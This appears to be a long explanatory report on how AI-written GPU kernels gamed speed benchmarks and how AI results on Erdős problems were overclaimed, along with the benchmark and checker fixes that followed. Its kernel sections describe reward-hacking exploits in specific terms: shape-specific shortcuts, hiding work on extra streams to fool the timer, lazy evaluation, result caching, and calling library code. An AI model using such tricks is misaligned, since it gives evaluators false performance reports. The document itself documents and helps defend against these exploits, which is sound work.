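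The kernel's source code contains a full convolution, with loops over channels and positions, and computes the average. It never uses that average, and instead writes the constant 1, with a comment that softmax of a single value is always 1. Compilers normally delete calculations whose results go unused, so the program that ran probably contained no convolution. A reviewer who only skimmed the source could have missed this, because the convolution code is still there.

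The kernel is correct for every input, and a good enough compiler could legitimately make the same simplification. But a real network has hardly any reason to apply softmax to one number, so the speedup won't carry over to anything people run. The flaw is in the task, and it would be wrong to report 124x as the speedup of a convolution.

Zhang and colleagues found a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so ReLU changed none of them. The kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374x. This is plainly reward hacking, because the kernel gives wrong answers whenever an input of that shape contains a negative number. A test that varied only the input shapes might have missed it.

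### Work that the timer misses

The measured times in all these examples were accurate. Other exploits leave the answer correct but falsify the time. A GPU takes its work from queues called *streams*. KernelBench's harness put markers in the main stream before and after running the kernel, and measured the time between them. A kernel can open a second stream and do its work there. The main stream then has no work between the markers, so the GPU reaches the end marker almost at once. The harness waits for every stream to finish before checking the answer, so the answer passes. If a job takes 2 ms to run but only 0.02 ms to hand over to another stream, it would look 100 times faster than it is.

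METR dropped 17 solutions that used streams because it couldn't time them reliably. The same timing fault had a much larger effect on a claim from July 2025. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast kernels and announced an average speedup of 17.7x on KernelBench, with a maximum of 449x. They later reported that 82 of the 250 kernels in their initial version hid work on extra streams, which led to an overall speedup of 18x. That is very close to the announced average, so the timing fault probably explains most of it. After they fixed the timing, the average was 3.12x, the median 1.42x and the maximum 120x.

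Outsiders contributed to the correction. One tester, commenting on *CUDA-L1* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, complained of faulty timing and weak baselines. They had picked five problems at random and found speedups below 1.5x after repairing the benchmark and removing optimisations that PyTorch already offers. The team replied that it had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines. As with Sakana, the correction was uneven. The paper's abstract still gives speedups of 17.7x and 449x, while its results section gives 3.12x and 120x.

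The corrected maximum speedup of 120x doesn't hold up either. DeepReinforce calls it the most impressive speedup and explains that the kernel "skips the entire computation" when a certain setting is zero. The reference code shown for this kernel takes the minimum of each number and a fixed value, then clamps the result to a range. With that value and the bottom of the range both at zero, the first step leaves nothing above zero and the second raises everything below zero to zero, so the output is always zero. Zhang and colleagues excluded a task with this sequence of steps for that reason.

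Li and colleagues guarded against measurement noise by giving each kernel a GPU to itself, alternating it with the reference in random order and confirming any speedup above 3x on a second GPU. These steps don't catch systematic errors such as those from hidden streams, because a kernel that hides its work this way gets the same false time on every GPU.

They also describe two exploits that postpone or avoid the work. In *lazy evaluation*, the kernel returns an object that only stores its inputs, and the multiplication happens when the harness compares the answer with the reference, after timing has ended. GitHub users discovered this exploit. In *result caching*, the kernel stores each output under the memory address of its input and returns that output again when a new input has the same address. The old output ought to fail the correctness test, but it sometimes passed because the test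 allowed small differences. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports apparent speedups above 1000x from cached outputs.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes to stop kernels from replacing the timing functions. It also measures each kernel inside a complete AI framework, where work hidden on another stream still delays the final result.

In some exploits, the answer is correct and the measured time can be accurate, but the model did not write the kernel that was timed. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists solutions that call PyTorch's own operation, or that define a new kernel and never run it.

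Developers have tried to prevent these exploits by instructing agents and reviewing their code. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* adds rules against exploits to every agent's first prompt, but Li and colleagues found that prompting wasn't enough to stop hidden streams and had to change the timer. DeepReinforce used the model DeepSeek-R1 to look for exploits in suspicious code and reports a detection accuracy of just over 60%. Checks this accurate can help reviewers choose which kernels to read first, but they are far too unreliable to replace reading them.

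Gimlet Labs' *Speeding up PyTorch inference on Apple devices with AI-generated Metal kernels* is harder to assess. It first reported results on the original KernelBench and now adds a rerun on the revised version, with a speedup of 1.22x. Intology (2025) announced in November 2025 that its system Locus had outperformed human experts at AI research and set a new best result on kernel tasks. Until someone publishes a rerun, the kernel result is untested and shouldn't be counted as withdrawn.

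### Measuring against the hardware

Another weakness of the original KernelBench was that many tasks were too short. PyTorch's ReLU took 0.013 ms, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide any difference in the kernel itself. In KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the tasks so that most take between 1 and 15 ms, and ReLU now takes about 7 ms. Comparing run times with the hardware's minimum, as the lab does, would have exposed the 374x ReLU kernel immediately, because ReLU does almost no arithmetic and PyTorch's version already spends its time moving data.

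The minimum runtime should be calculated from the operations the answer requires, which may be far fewer than the reference code performs. For the diagonal matrix, counting the reference code's operations gives a minimum of 2.05 ms, so a kernel that finishes in 0.04 ms would wrongly seem physically impossible. A kernel that beats the calculated minimum has either skipped necessary work or found a better formula, and someone has to read the code to learn which.

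*SOL-ExecBench*, Nvidia's benchmark from March 2026, scores kernels against the hardware's speed limit as well as a baseline. It has 235 problems from 124 AI models. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the limit, so a slow baseline inflates the results less. On the diagonal task, for example, a kernel that took 0.2 ms would be ten times faster than the full multiplication but still five times slower than the chip allows. Nvidia's software derives the limits from reference code, so wasteful code could distort the limits too. The team ran an AI agent on every candidate problem and dropped those that the agent could game. The harness also fixes the chip's clock speed, clears its cache and runs each submission in a separate process.

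*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Huawei's benchmark for its own Ascend chips, follows a similar plan. It covers 53 operations, each with 20 public test cases and 80 hidden ones, so a developer can't tune a kernel to the whole test. It starts a fresh process for each operation and scores speed on a scale from a PyTorch baseline to a calculated hardware limit. Speed counts for 50 of the 100 points, and a submission earns none of those 50 unless the harness can trace the work to the submitted kernel, which removes the reward for calling an existing library. Gao and colleagues admit that they can't yet observe all streams reliably, so they restrict kernels that use several, and that they leave precompiled code to human reviewers.

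### Where AI-written kernels stand in 2026

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford did the most direct rerun of recent models. In May 2026 they gave seven leading models KernelBench's tasks, with five attempts each and no feedback, and kept the fastest correct kernel. They then made the test stricter by turning on TF32 for the baseline and adding hidden inputs that were three times larger, a hundred times smaller, or negative. The average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. No model averaged above 1x at any level of difficulty.

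Most of that drop came from changing the baseline. On the short sequences of level 2, enabling TF32 in the PyTorch baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and adding hidden inputs lowered it further to 0.85x. Hidden inputs mattered more on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x before TF32 lowered it to 0.90x. Evaluators who caught every cheating kernel but kept the old baseline would still have wrongly concluded that the model beats PyTorch on average.

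Letting PyTorch use TF32 is fair if the kernel may use it too, even though TF32 is less precise than the 32-bit arithmetic in the task. *SOL-ExecBench* treats a kernel that lowers its precision as an exploit, which is also fair if the baseline is held to the same rule. KernelBench favored the kernel, which could use TF32 and pass while the baseline ran without it.

The kernels can still be useful despite an average of 0.88x. GPT-5.5's kernels beat the stronger baseline on 52% of single operations, 65% of short sequences and 32% of whole networks, and a user can keep PyTorch for the rest. However, 28% of its correct kernels needed more memory than PyTorch did.

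Agents that can test and revise their kernels do considerably better than models that answer once. The agent that Nvidia ran on *SOL-ExecBench* reached a median score of 0.73, well above the baseline of 0.5, after the harness had rejected its exploits. In February 2025, METR's agents could not adapt the expert-written FlashAttention 2 kernel to new constraints. By August 2026, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reported state-of-the-art kernels from agents whose code no person had reviewed or edited. People still set up the evaluation, enforced the rules against exploits and stepped in when the search stalled.

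## Checking whether a result is new: the Erdős claims of October 2025

Checking a proof again can't reveal that it is old in the way that rerunning a program can reveal a false speedup. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement relied on correct but old solutions, one of them from 1961. Its error was to call the problems "unsolved", which treated a label on one mathematician's website as a statement about the whole literature.

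### What "open" means on Bloom's website

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in more than 1,500 papers and in letters to colleagues. He offered prizes for many of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. They range from minor curiosities to central problems of number theory, so solving an Erdős problem can be a small achievement or a great one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved. In 2023 he began a list for his own use, then put it online. At the end of October 2025 it held 1,105 problems, 685 of them marked as open.

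The label "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. "Do not assume that an 'unsolved' problem is in fact unsolved," he writes in the site's FAQ, where he also admits that the statuses aren't up to date. By December 2025 the site also carried a disclaimer in which Bloom explains that "open" reflects his current belief and that he may have missed a solution.

Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, take the label "open" to mean roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one. A failed search is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved, because the solutions are as scattered as the problems. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students. He later found that Endre Szemerédi had solved it in 1976, in a paper whose title, "On a problem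 of P. Erdős", doesn't identify the problem. Between January 2024 and August 2025, before OpenAI's search, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

Other collections have the same weakness. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a set of open research problems for testing AI, dropped a group theory question after a review of an earlier version showed that the answer was already published.

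### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

The claim grew over about a week, in posts on X by three people at OpenAI.

| Date | Author | Wording | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Sébastien Bubeck, researcher | GPT-5 Pro "just 'solved'" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago" | Yes |
| By 17 October | Mark Sellke, researcher | Thousands of queries "found solutions to 10 Erdős problems that were listed as open", and partial progress on 11 more | Mostly, though "found solutions" is ambiguous |
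| By 17 October | Kevin Weil, vice president for science | GPT-5 "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all "open for decades" | No |

Bubeck's post began by calling the model "superhuman at literature search", which made clear that he was not claiming a new proof. Sellke wrote that the problems were "listed as open", meaning open on Bloom's list. Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which was false because the problems had already been solved.

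Weil also repeated two counts that were slightly too high. One of the ten solutions covers only the second of problem 883's two parts. One of the eleven cases of progress, on problem 1041, appears in Sawhney and Sellke's later paper as the correction of a misprint.

Reports disagree on the dates. eWeek dates Bubeck's first post to 12 October, but Bubeck later called it his "October 11 tweet"; time zones may explain the difference. Olson places the blunder "over the weekend", which would mean 18 or 19 October, but Weil's post must be older, because Bloom replied to it on Friday 17 October. Marcus writes in *Erdosgate* that Bubeck posted again that Friday and that the post was deleted the next day. So the claim spread on Friday, and OpenAI's researchers began to back down on Saturday.

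Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had only found papers he hadn't known about. (The Decoder misquotes him as using the milder word "misinterpretation".) Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to OpenAI's claim with "this is embarrassing". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Hoisted by their own GPTards", a pun on "hoist with one's own petard". Both men worked for competitors of OpenAI, but Bloom did not, and their criticism rested on his correction.

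Weil deleted his post and admitted the error. He had misunderstood Sellke's post, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down*. This is believable, since "found solutions" can mean finding a proof or a paper that contains one. But the words "listed as open" should have prompted Weil to ask Sellke, who could have quickly explained what he meant.

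Bubeck also deleted his second post and at first said that people had misunderstood him. A few days later he wrote a longer explanation, which Marcus quotes. Bubeck accepted that his posts had "created a lot of unnecessary confusion" and said he was excited about how GPT-5 helps researchers find and connect existing knowledge. He called the word "solved" in his first post "tongue-in-cheek".

Marcus doesn't believe Bubeck. The explanation is convincing for the post of 11 October, because the second half of the sentence shows that it was a joke, but it is a poor excuse for the post of 17 October. As The Decoder points out, Bubeck knew by then what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase.

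### Problem 339 and the paper that had solved it

Problem 339 concerns sums of numbers from a fixed set. A set A of whole numbers is a *basis of order r* if every sufficiently large whole number is the sum of at most r members of A, with repeats allowed. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are a basis of order 4, because every positive whole number is a sum of at most four squares. Some numbers need repeats, such as 12, which is 4 + 4 + 4 but is not a sum of different squares.

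In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham considered sums with exactly r terms, all different. This restriction excludes many numbers, and they asked whether those that remain always have *positive lower density*, meaning that their share of the numbers from 1 to N stays above some fixed positive level once N is large enough. The even numbers have positive lower density because their share stays close to one half, but the squares don't because their share shrinks toward zero, from 10% of the numbers up to 100 to 0.1% of the numbers up to a million.

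The case of two terms has a very short proof. Suppose every large number is a sum of exactly two members of A. A number of the form a + a is even, so two members that add up to an odd number must be different. Every large odd number is therefore a sum of two different members, so at least half of all large numbers can be written this way. The argument doesn't extend to three terms, because an odd sum such as 2 + 2 + 3 can contain a repeat.

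The general case needed a research paper. Hegyvári, Hennecart and Plagne recall in *Answer to a question by Burr and Erdős on restricted addition* that they had already proved the answer is yes. Their proof appeared in 2003 in the *Journal für die reine und angewandte Mathematik*, so Bubeck's "20 years ago" was about right. *Problem #339*, a copy of the corrected database entry, credits them with answering both this question and a second one that Erdős and Graham asked about the same sums.

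The 2003 paper was not obscure. Its title is *A proof of two Erdős' conjectures on restricted addition and further results*, which even names Erdős. However, someone starting from Bloom's page would have had three difficulties in finding it:

- "Restricted addition" is the specialists' term for sums without repeats. Neither word appears in the problem as Bloom's site states it, and the title doesn't identify the two conjectures.
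- The number 339 is Bloom's own label, so it can't appear in a paper from 2003.
- Erdős and Graham asked the question in a 100-page survey full of other problems, which about 700 later works cite. At two minutes for each of those, checking them all would take 23 hours.

Visitors to Bloom's site had discussed the problem without finding the paper. Sawhney told Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, that he thought the problem looked too approachable to still be open. He gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page, and the model found the solution on the first query.

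### What the literature search was worth

After this success, Sawhney and Sellke ran the same kind of search on every problem the site marked as open. They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a screenshot of it, and asked it to look for a published solution despite the label. They used software to send many queries in parallel, and GPT-5 also filtered the answers. The ten solutions were about 1.4% of the roughly 700 problems then open.

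Two of the ten show why ordinary search engines had failed. Problem 515 concerns functions of a complex variable that are smooth everywhere and aren't polynomials. For such a function f, Erdős asked whether some path to infinity makes the integral of |f|^(−λ) finite for every positive λ. A paper from 1984 studies integrals of e^(−F), where F belongs to a broad class of functions called subharmonic. Choosing F = λ log|f| gives

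e^(−F) = e^(−λ log|f|) = |f|^(−λ)

so Erdős's question is a special case. Searching for his formula would hardly lead to this paper, which is about something more general and doesn't mention him. The step also depends on a detail. Where f is zero, log|f| falls to minus infinity, and the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of "subharmonic" allows this. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that made the definition clear.

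Problem 1043 concerns the region where a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 has absolute value at most 1. The question is whether every such region has a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line. Christian Pommerenke showed that the answer is no by finding a region whose projection onto every line is longer than 2.386. He mentioned this in 1961 in a brief remark between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper does not mention it. Most of the argument was in an earlier article in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

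Sawhney and Sellke found the references generally accurate and saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a solution, though it sometimes overstated partial progress. They aren't neutral judges, since Sellke worked for OpenAI and Sawhney later joined it. But anyone can look up the papers, and Bloom confirmed that they solve the problems. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, writing in the same collection, also found that GPT-5 rarely invented references. It did so once, and when he complained, it named a highly relevant paper but gave the wrong authors.

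Bloom, the announcement's main critic, called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "already useful and impressive enough". According to The Decoder, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, saw this kind of work as AI's most immediate use in mathematics, ahead of solving the hardest problems. That was a fair assessment in October 2025, though AI systems have since proved open conjectures too. An accurate announcement would have been good news for anyone who works on these problems, because nobody now needs to spend months on a question that Pommerenke answered in 1961.

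Bloom, Tao and others soon began posting searches that found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a result a "soft certificate" that a problem is probably still open. How reliable it is depends on how many existing solutions the search would miss. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. The problem was still marked as open, so OpenAI's search two months earlier had apparently missed that paper. According to Quanta Magazine, Barreto said he had now made this mistake twice and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

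A short calculation shows how much doubt remains after a failed search. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a published solution exists, and let s be the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, then

remaining chance = p(1 − s) ÷ (1 − ps)

Suppose s, the chance that a search finds an earlier solution if one exists, is 80%. For a random problem on the list, p, the chance that an earlier solution exists, might be 5%, and it falls to about 1% after a search finds nothing. For a problem that an AI system has just solved, p should be higher, because a problem solved long ago is more likely to be easy and its solution may be in the training data. If p is 50%, the chance after a search finds nothing is still about 17%. These values are only illustrative, but they show why a search that is good enough for maintaining a database may not be good enough for announcing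 a breakthrough.

### Right answers, wrong credit

Sakana's claim about its kernels failed because the harness mismeasured them, and a better measurement exposed the mistake. The Erdős proofs would pass every test of correctness, including a line-by-line computer check. Only someone who knew the literature, or how Bloom used the word "open", could see what was wrong with the claim.

The error also came from people, not the model. The prompts asked for published solutions and the model gave references to them, so Olson was wrong to write that GPT-5 had "regurgitated" the answers "as its own". Weil left out the credit when he summarised the result. OpenAI therefore had to give up its headline but none of the underlying work, whereas Sakana had to give up some of its results. The ten entries on Bloom's site are also better than before.

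Literature search can still turn into reward hacking if a developer scores a model by the share of "open" problems for which it returns a correct proof. Looking up an old paper is then the easiest way to score, and a grader that checks only correctness will give it full marks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading a later Google DeepMind result as such a score. DeepMind's team screened 700 of Bloom's open problems and reported 13 successes, but the 13 include solutions found in the literature, and nobody had independently checked that all 700 were open.

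### How to check whether a result is new

1. Read the database's definition of "open". Find out who sets the status, what they checked and when. Compare the problem with its original source as well, because Bloom sometimes rewords Erdős's questions and a misprint can make a hard problem easy.

2. Search for the idea as well as the wording. Look for older terms, for more general theorems that include the result as a special case, and for papers in other languages. A language model can do much of this from the bare statement, but the request matters. GPT-5 had given Guruswami and Gopalan Alon's proof without naming him, but when they later asked in a new session whether it knew anything about the question, it cited his paper, *Graph-Codes*. So it is worth asking "is this known?" in a fresh session, even when the first session produced a complete proof.

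3. Ask specialists before announcing anything. Bloom could have corrected Weil's post before it went out. For a harder case, ask people who work on that exact topic, and ask more than one, since experts forget too. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI systems a test made of problems from their own unpublished work. Howlett reports that a partial proof of one problem soon turned up in an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had set it.

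4. Read the transcript to see whether the system searched the web and whether it cited a source. Open every source it cites, because a citation can be invented. Before it found the correct proof, GPT-5 told Guruswami and Gopalan that one of them had asked their question on an online forum and received an answer, and neither was true. If the transcript shows no search, the system may still have remembered the result from training. Bubeck dealt with both possibilities in an experiment in August 2025, when he asked GPT-5 Pro to improve a theorem in the first version of a recent paper. The authors had already published a stronger version, so he read the model's reasoning to make sure it hadn't looked that up. He also chose a paper too recent to be in the training data, and compared the model's proof with the published one, which used a different argument.

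## Separating new proofs from known ones since October 2025

Seven months after OpenAI gave up its claim to have solved ten open Erdős problems, one of its internal models disproved the *unit distance conjecture*, a famous Erdős problem from 1946. The company announced the result on 20 May 2026.

The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n. A finer grid gives more. On a grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 5. Four are in its row and column, and eight are at an angle, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these distances into 1, which makes about 6n pairs. Erdős found grids with n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, so the number grows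 slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI's model found an arrangement that does, using tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

This was very unlikely to be a rediscovery. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians generally believed the conjecture, so a published counterexample would have been big news. If specialists would know of an earlier solution 99% of the time, the chance that the result was old falls from 17% in the earlier calculation to 1%. Timothy Gowers, one of nine mathematicians who commented on the proof in a companion paper, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

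That spring, the amateur mathematician Liam Price had also given GPT-5.4 Pro the bare statement of problem 1196 and received a solution. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Physics World notes that people had worked on it for 60 years.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe one that proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The function's zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the stronger statement that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2.

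### The Gemini case study

Most AI answers to Erdős problems were much less remarkable. From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) followed Tao's advice and highlighted the failures as well as the successes.

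Aletheia checks its own answers, and 212 passed. Mathematicians then graded these and reached a verdict on 200. They left the other 12 undecided, for example because the question was too open-ended.

| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct as intended, but already published | 9 | 4.5% |
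| Correct as intended and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Like the kernels that passed KernelBench's flawed tasks, the 50 answers in the second row solve the problem as written but not the one its author had in mind. Aletheia had not been given the conventions of Bloom's site, so it often interpreted a technical term in a valid sense that differed from the site's. In other cases, the question had been miscopied onto the site, or Erdős himself had stated it badly.

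The four new results account for 0.6% of the 700 problems, and two of them answer only one part of a problem with several parts. A third, on problem 652, follows immediately from published theorems. The team considered only the solution to problem 1051 even slightly non-trivial, and judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four open problems but doesn't mention that two of the solutions are partial.

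In five of the nine published cases, Aletheia identified an existing solution in the literature. In the other four, it produced a proof, and people later found an earlier one. The team read its reasoning logs and saw no sign that it had copied the earlier proofs. They couldn't rule out that it had learned them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

The team spent longer searching the literature than checking the proofs, and the number of new results, once nine, shrank as the search went on. It fell when outside experts read the solutions, and again after the paper appeared online, when problem 935 turned out to have a published solution. Every reduction came from finding earlier solutions in the literature, and none from a mathematical error. The survey *From Solvers to Research* still gives the earlier count of five new solutions and eight old ones, which the team has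 since corrected.

Feng and colleagues say that human mathematicians rarely duplicate published results in this way. Their explanation is that many of these solutions went unnoticed because they are so simple. For instance, problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. The team suspects that people also found the apparently new solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

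### A known answer that surfaced late: problem 397

Problem 397 shows how simple such a solution can be. Write B(n) for the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, so that B(1) = 2, B(2) = 6, B(3) = 20 and B(4) = 70. The problem asks whether a product of such numbers can equal a product of different ones in only finitely many ways. An example is

B(2) × B(6) × B(49) = B(3) × B(4) × B(50)

This is easy to check without computing the largest numbers. B(n + 1) is (4n + 2) ÷ (n + 1) times B(n), so B(50) is 198 ÷ 50 = 3.96 times B(49). On the other side, B(2) × B(6) is 6 × 924 = 5,544 and B(3) × B(4) is 20 × 70 = 1,400, so their ratio is also 3.96.

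The example belongs to an infinite family. For any whole number a from 2 upward, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

B(a) × B(2a + 2) × B(c) = B(a + 1) × B(2a) × B(c + 1)

because the rule above makes both B(c + 1) ÷ B(c) and the matching ratio of the smaller terms equal to (4a + 1)(4a + 3) ÷ (2a + 1)². The answer to the problem is therefore no.

Aletheia found a counterexample in December 2025, but DeepMind held it back while checking the literature. Other people then obtained the same counterexample from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a proof-writing system from the start-up Harmonic, and announced it as new. Someone later noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A search of research papers is unlikely to have found the contest problem. Its solution may well have been in the training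 data of a language model, though nobody has shown this for either system.

### From a stored proof to a new combination

Contamination is therefore better treated as a range than as a yes-or-no question. Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* of a problem's "degree of contamination" with earlier literature. At one end, as Adamczewski explains, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Toward the other end, it applies or recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research.

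Several solutions to Erdős problems fall between new proofs and known ones. The solution to 652 needed little more than recognising which published theorems applied. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to 401, 728 and 729 seem to draw on earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance, and Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain them, stresses how closely they follow human arguments. Problem 281 is harder to classify. AI solved it with a new proof, but people then found that older work had already settled it by a different argument.

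OpenAI's August 2026 results lie further along the range. The company announced that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had made advances on ten problems. In one result, Astra proved that at least one group, a structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry, is not *sofic*, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate it in a particular way. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

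OpenAI had said that there had been no progress on the main result of the ten problems for at least a decade, but it later corrected this wording. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained that another of the proofs, on packing balls in spaces of many dimensions, presented an argument from his 2016 paper as new. He called this research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best in the paper to credit earlier ideas, and he blamed the company's publicity.

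The fault is smaller than that of October 2025 because the theorems were new this time, but leaving out the earlier papers still made the model's contribution look larger. For a result of this kind, it is more useful for a reviewer to ask the people whose papers the proof uses which step appears in no earlier paper. Asking only whether the result is new is too coarse.

### What a formally checked proof settles

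Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. All ten of the August results had Lean proofs, as did 42% of the October ones. Papers without a complete Lean proof still depend on human readers, who can miss mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found errors in three of its October manuscripts within a day.

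*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) explains that if Lean code faithfully represents the problem and compiles, the theorem is correct. The code must also contain no `sorry`, the word that Lean users write in place of a missing proof. Lean doesn't check who found an argument or when, so a proof copied from a 1977 paper passes just as a new one does. Aristotle's Lean proof for problem 397 was still correct after people noticed the Olympiad problem.

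The code can also fail to meet He's condition that it represent the problem faithfully. In May 2026 a second DeepMind team announced that its agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems", with every proof checked in Lean. Adamczewski found that the 353 items were Lean statements, some of them separate parts or variants of the same problem. The nine resolved statements belonged to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously solved four.

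Problem 741, one of the other three, concerns the "density" of a set but does not specify which of several definitions Erdős meant. The agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, and a third version remains open. These proofs are correct, but someone had to decide whether they answered Erdős's question.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Tao and others keep a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems. Citing this list, Scientific American reported in 2026 that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues counted only ten problems on which a language model had found something new by itself, eight solved completely and two in part. The two counts suggest about one new result for every ten problems, though they don't cover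 exactly the same work, since the public list also includes joint efforts by people and AI.

Such lists show what AI has done and not how often it succeeds. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) examined 50 records of open problems for which people had reported AI solutions, 14 of them explicitly related to Erdős, and warned against reading the sample as a definitive count of problems solved. In an essay based on his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao argues that most public evidence about AI's mathematical ability has four shortcomings:

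1. People announce successes and don't report failures.
2. They often leave out the cost, meaning the number of attempts and the computing power used.
3. They often don't say how much human guidance the system had.
4. They often don't say how far earlier literature had contaminated the problem.

Human guidance can be hard for outsiders to see. Barreto told *Quanta* that GPT-5.2 made little progress when it recognized a problem as unsolved, so he and Price learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier.

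OpenAI's October release met some of these objections. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results can be compared with the number of problems tried. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI also said that most results came from one prompt to one agent. However, the company published the prompts for only ten results, and the theorem on the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure.

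### FrontierMath Erdős

The research group Epoch AI built *FrontierMath Erdős* to measure success under fixed conditions. It consists of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from the 652 open problems on his site, taking only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. He had earlier objected to using his whole site as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

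A model can try each conjecture only once, and may spend at most $300 and work for at most 72 hours on it. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help or internet access, though it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Epoch addresses Tao's first three points by reporting every failure, fixing the budget and excluding human guidance.

Epoch also designed its checker on the assumption that a model might cheat, which Sakana had not done with its harness. A model could change a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, assume the result as an axiom, or switch off part of Lean's checking. The checker therefore compiles each submission in isolation and requires the statement and its definitions to match a trusted copy. It accepts only Lean's three standard axioms and rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core.

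Contamination remains partly unsolved. Using open problems rules out recall of a complete solution only if the problems really are open. Bloom's choices are safer than most because specialists have studied many of them for decades. Once a solution is published, however, it can enter the training data of later models. Epoch suggests dropping any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing models on the rest. *OpenFrontiers* has also had to change its set of open problems, moving four to its solved collection after solutions appeared in 2026.

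In the results published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two other OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and its successor, 5.1) solved none. Astra disproved problem 74, on graphs, for $218 and proved problem 126, on the prime factors of sums, for $247. It also disproved problem 1 in the same run, but Epoch didn't count this. Epoch had metered Astra's spending at another model's lower prices, and the solution had cost $405 at the correct prices.

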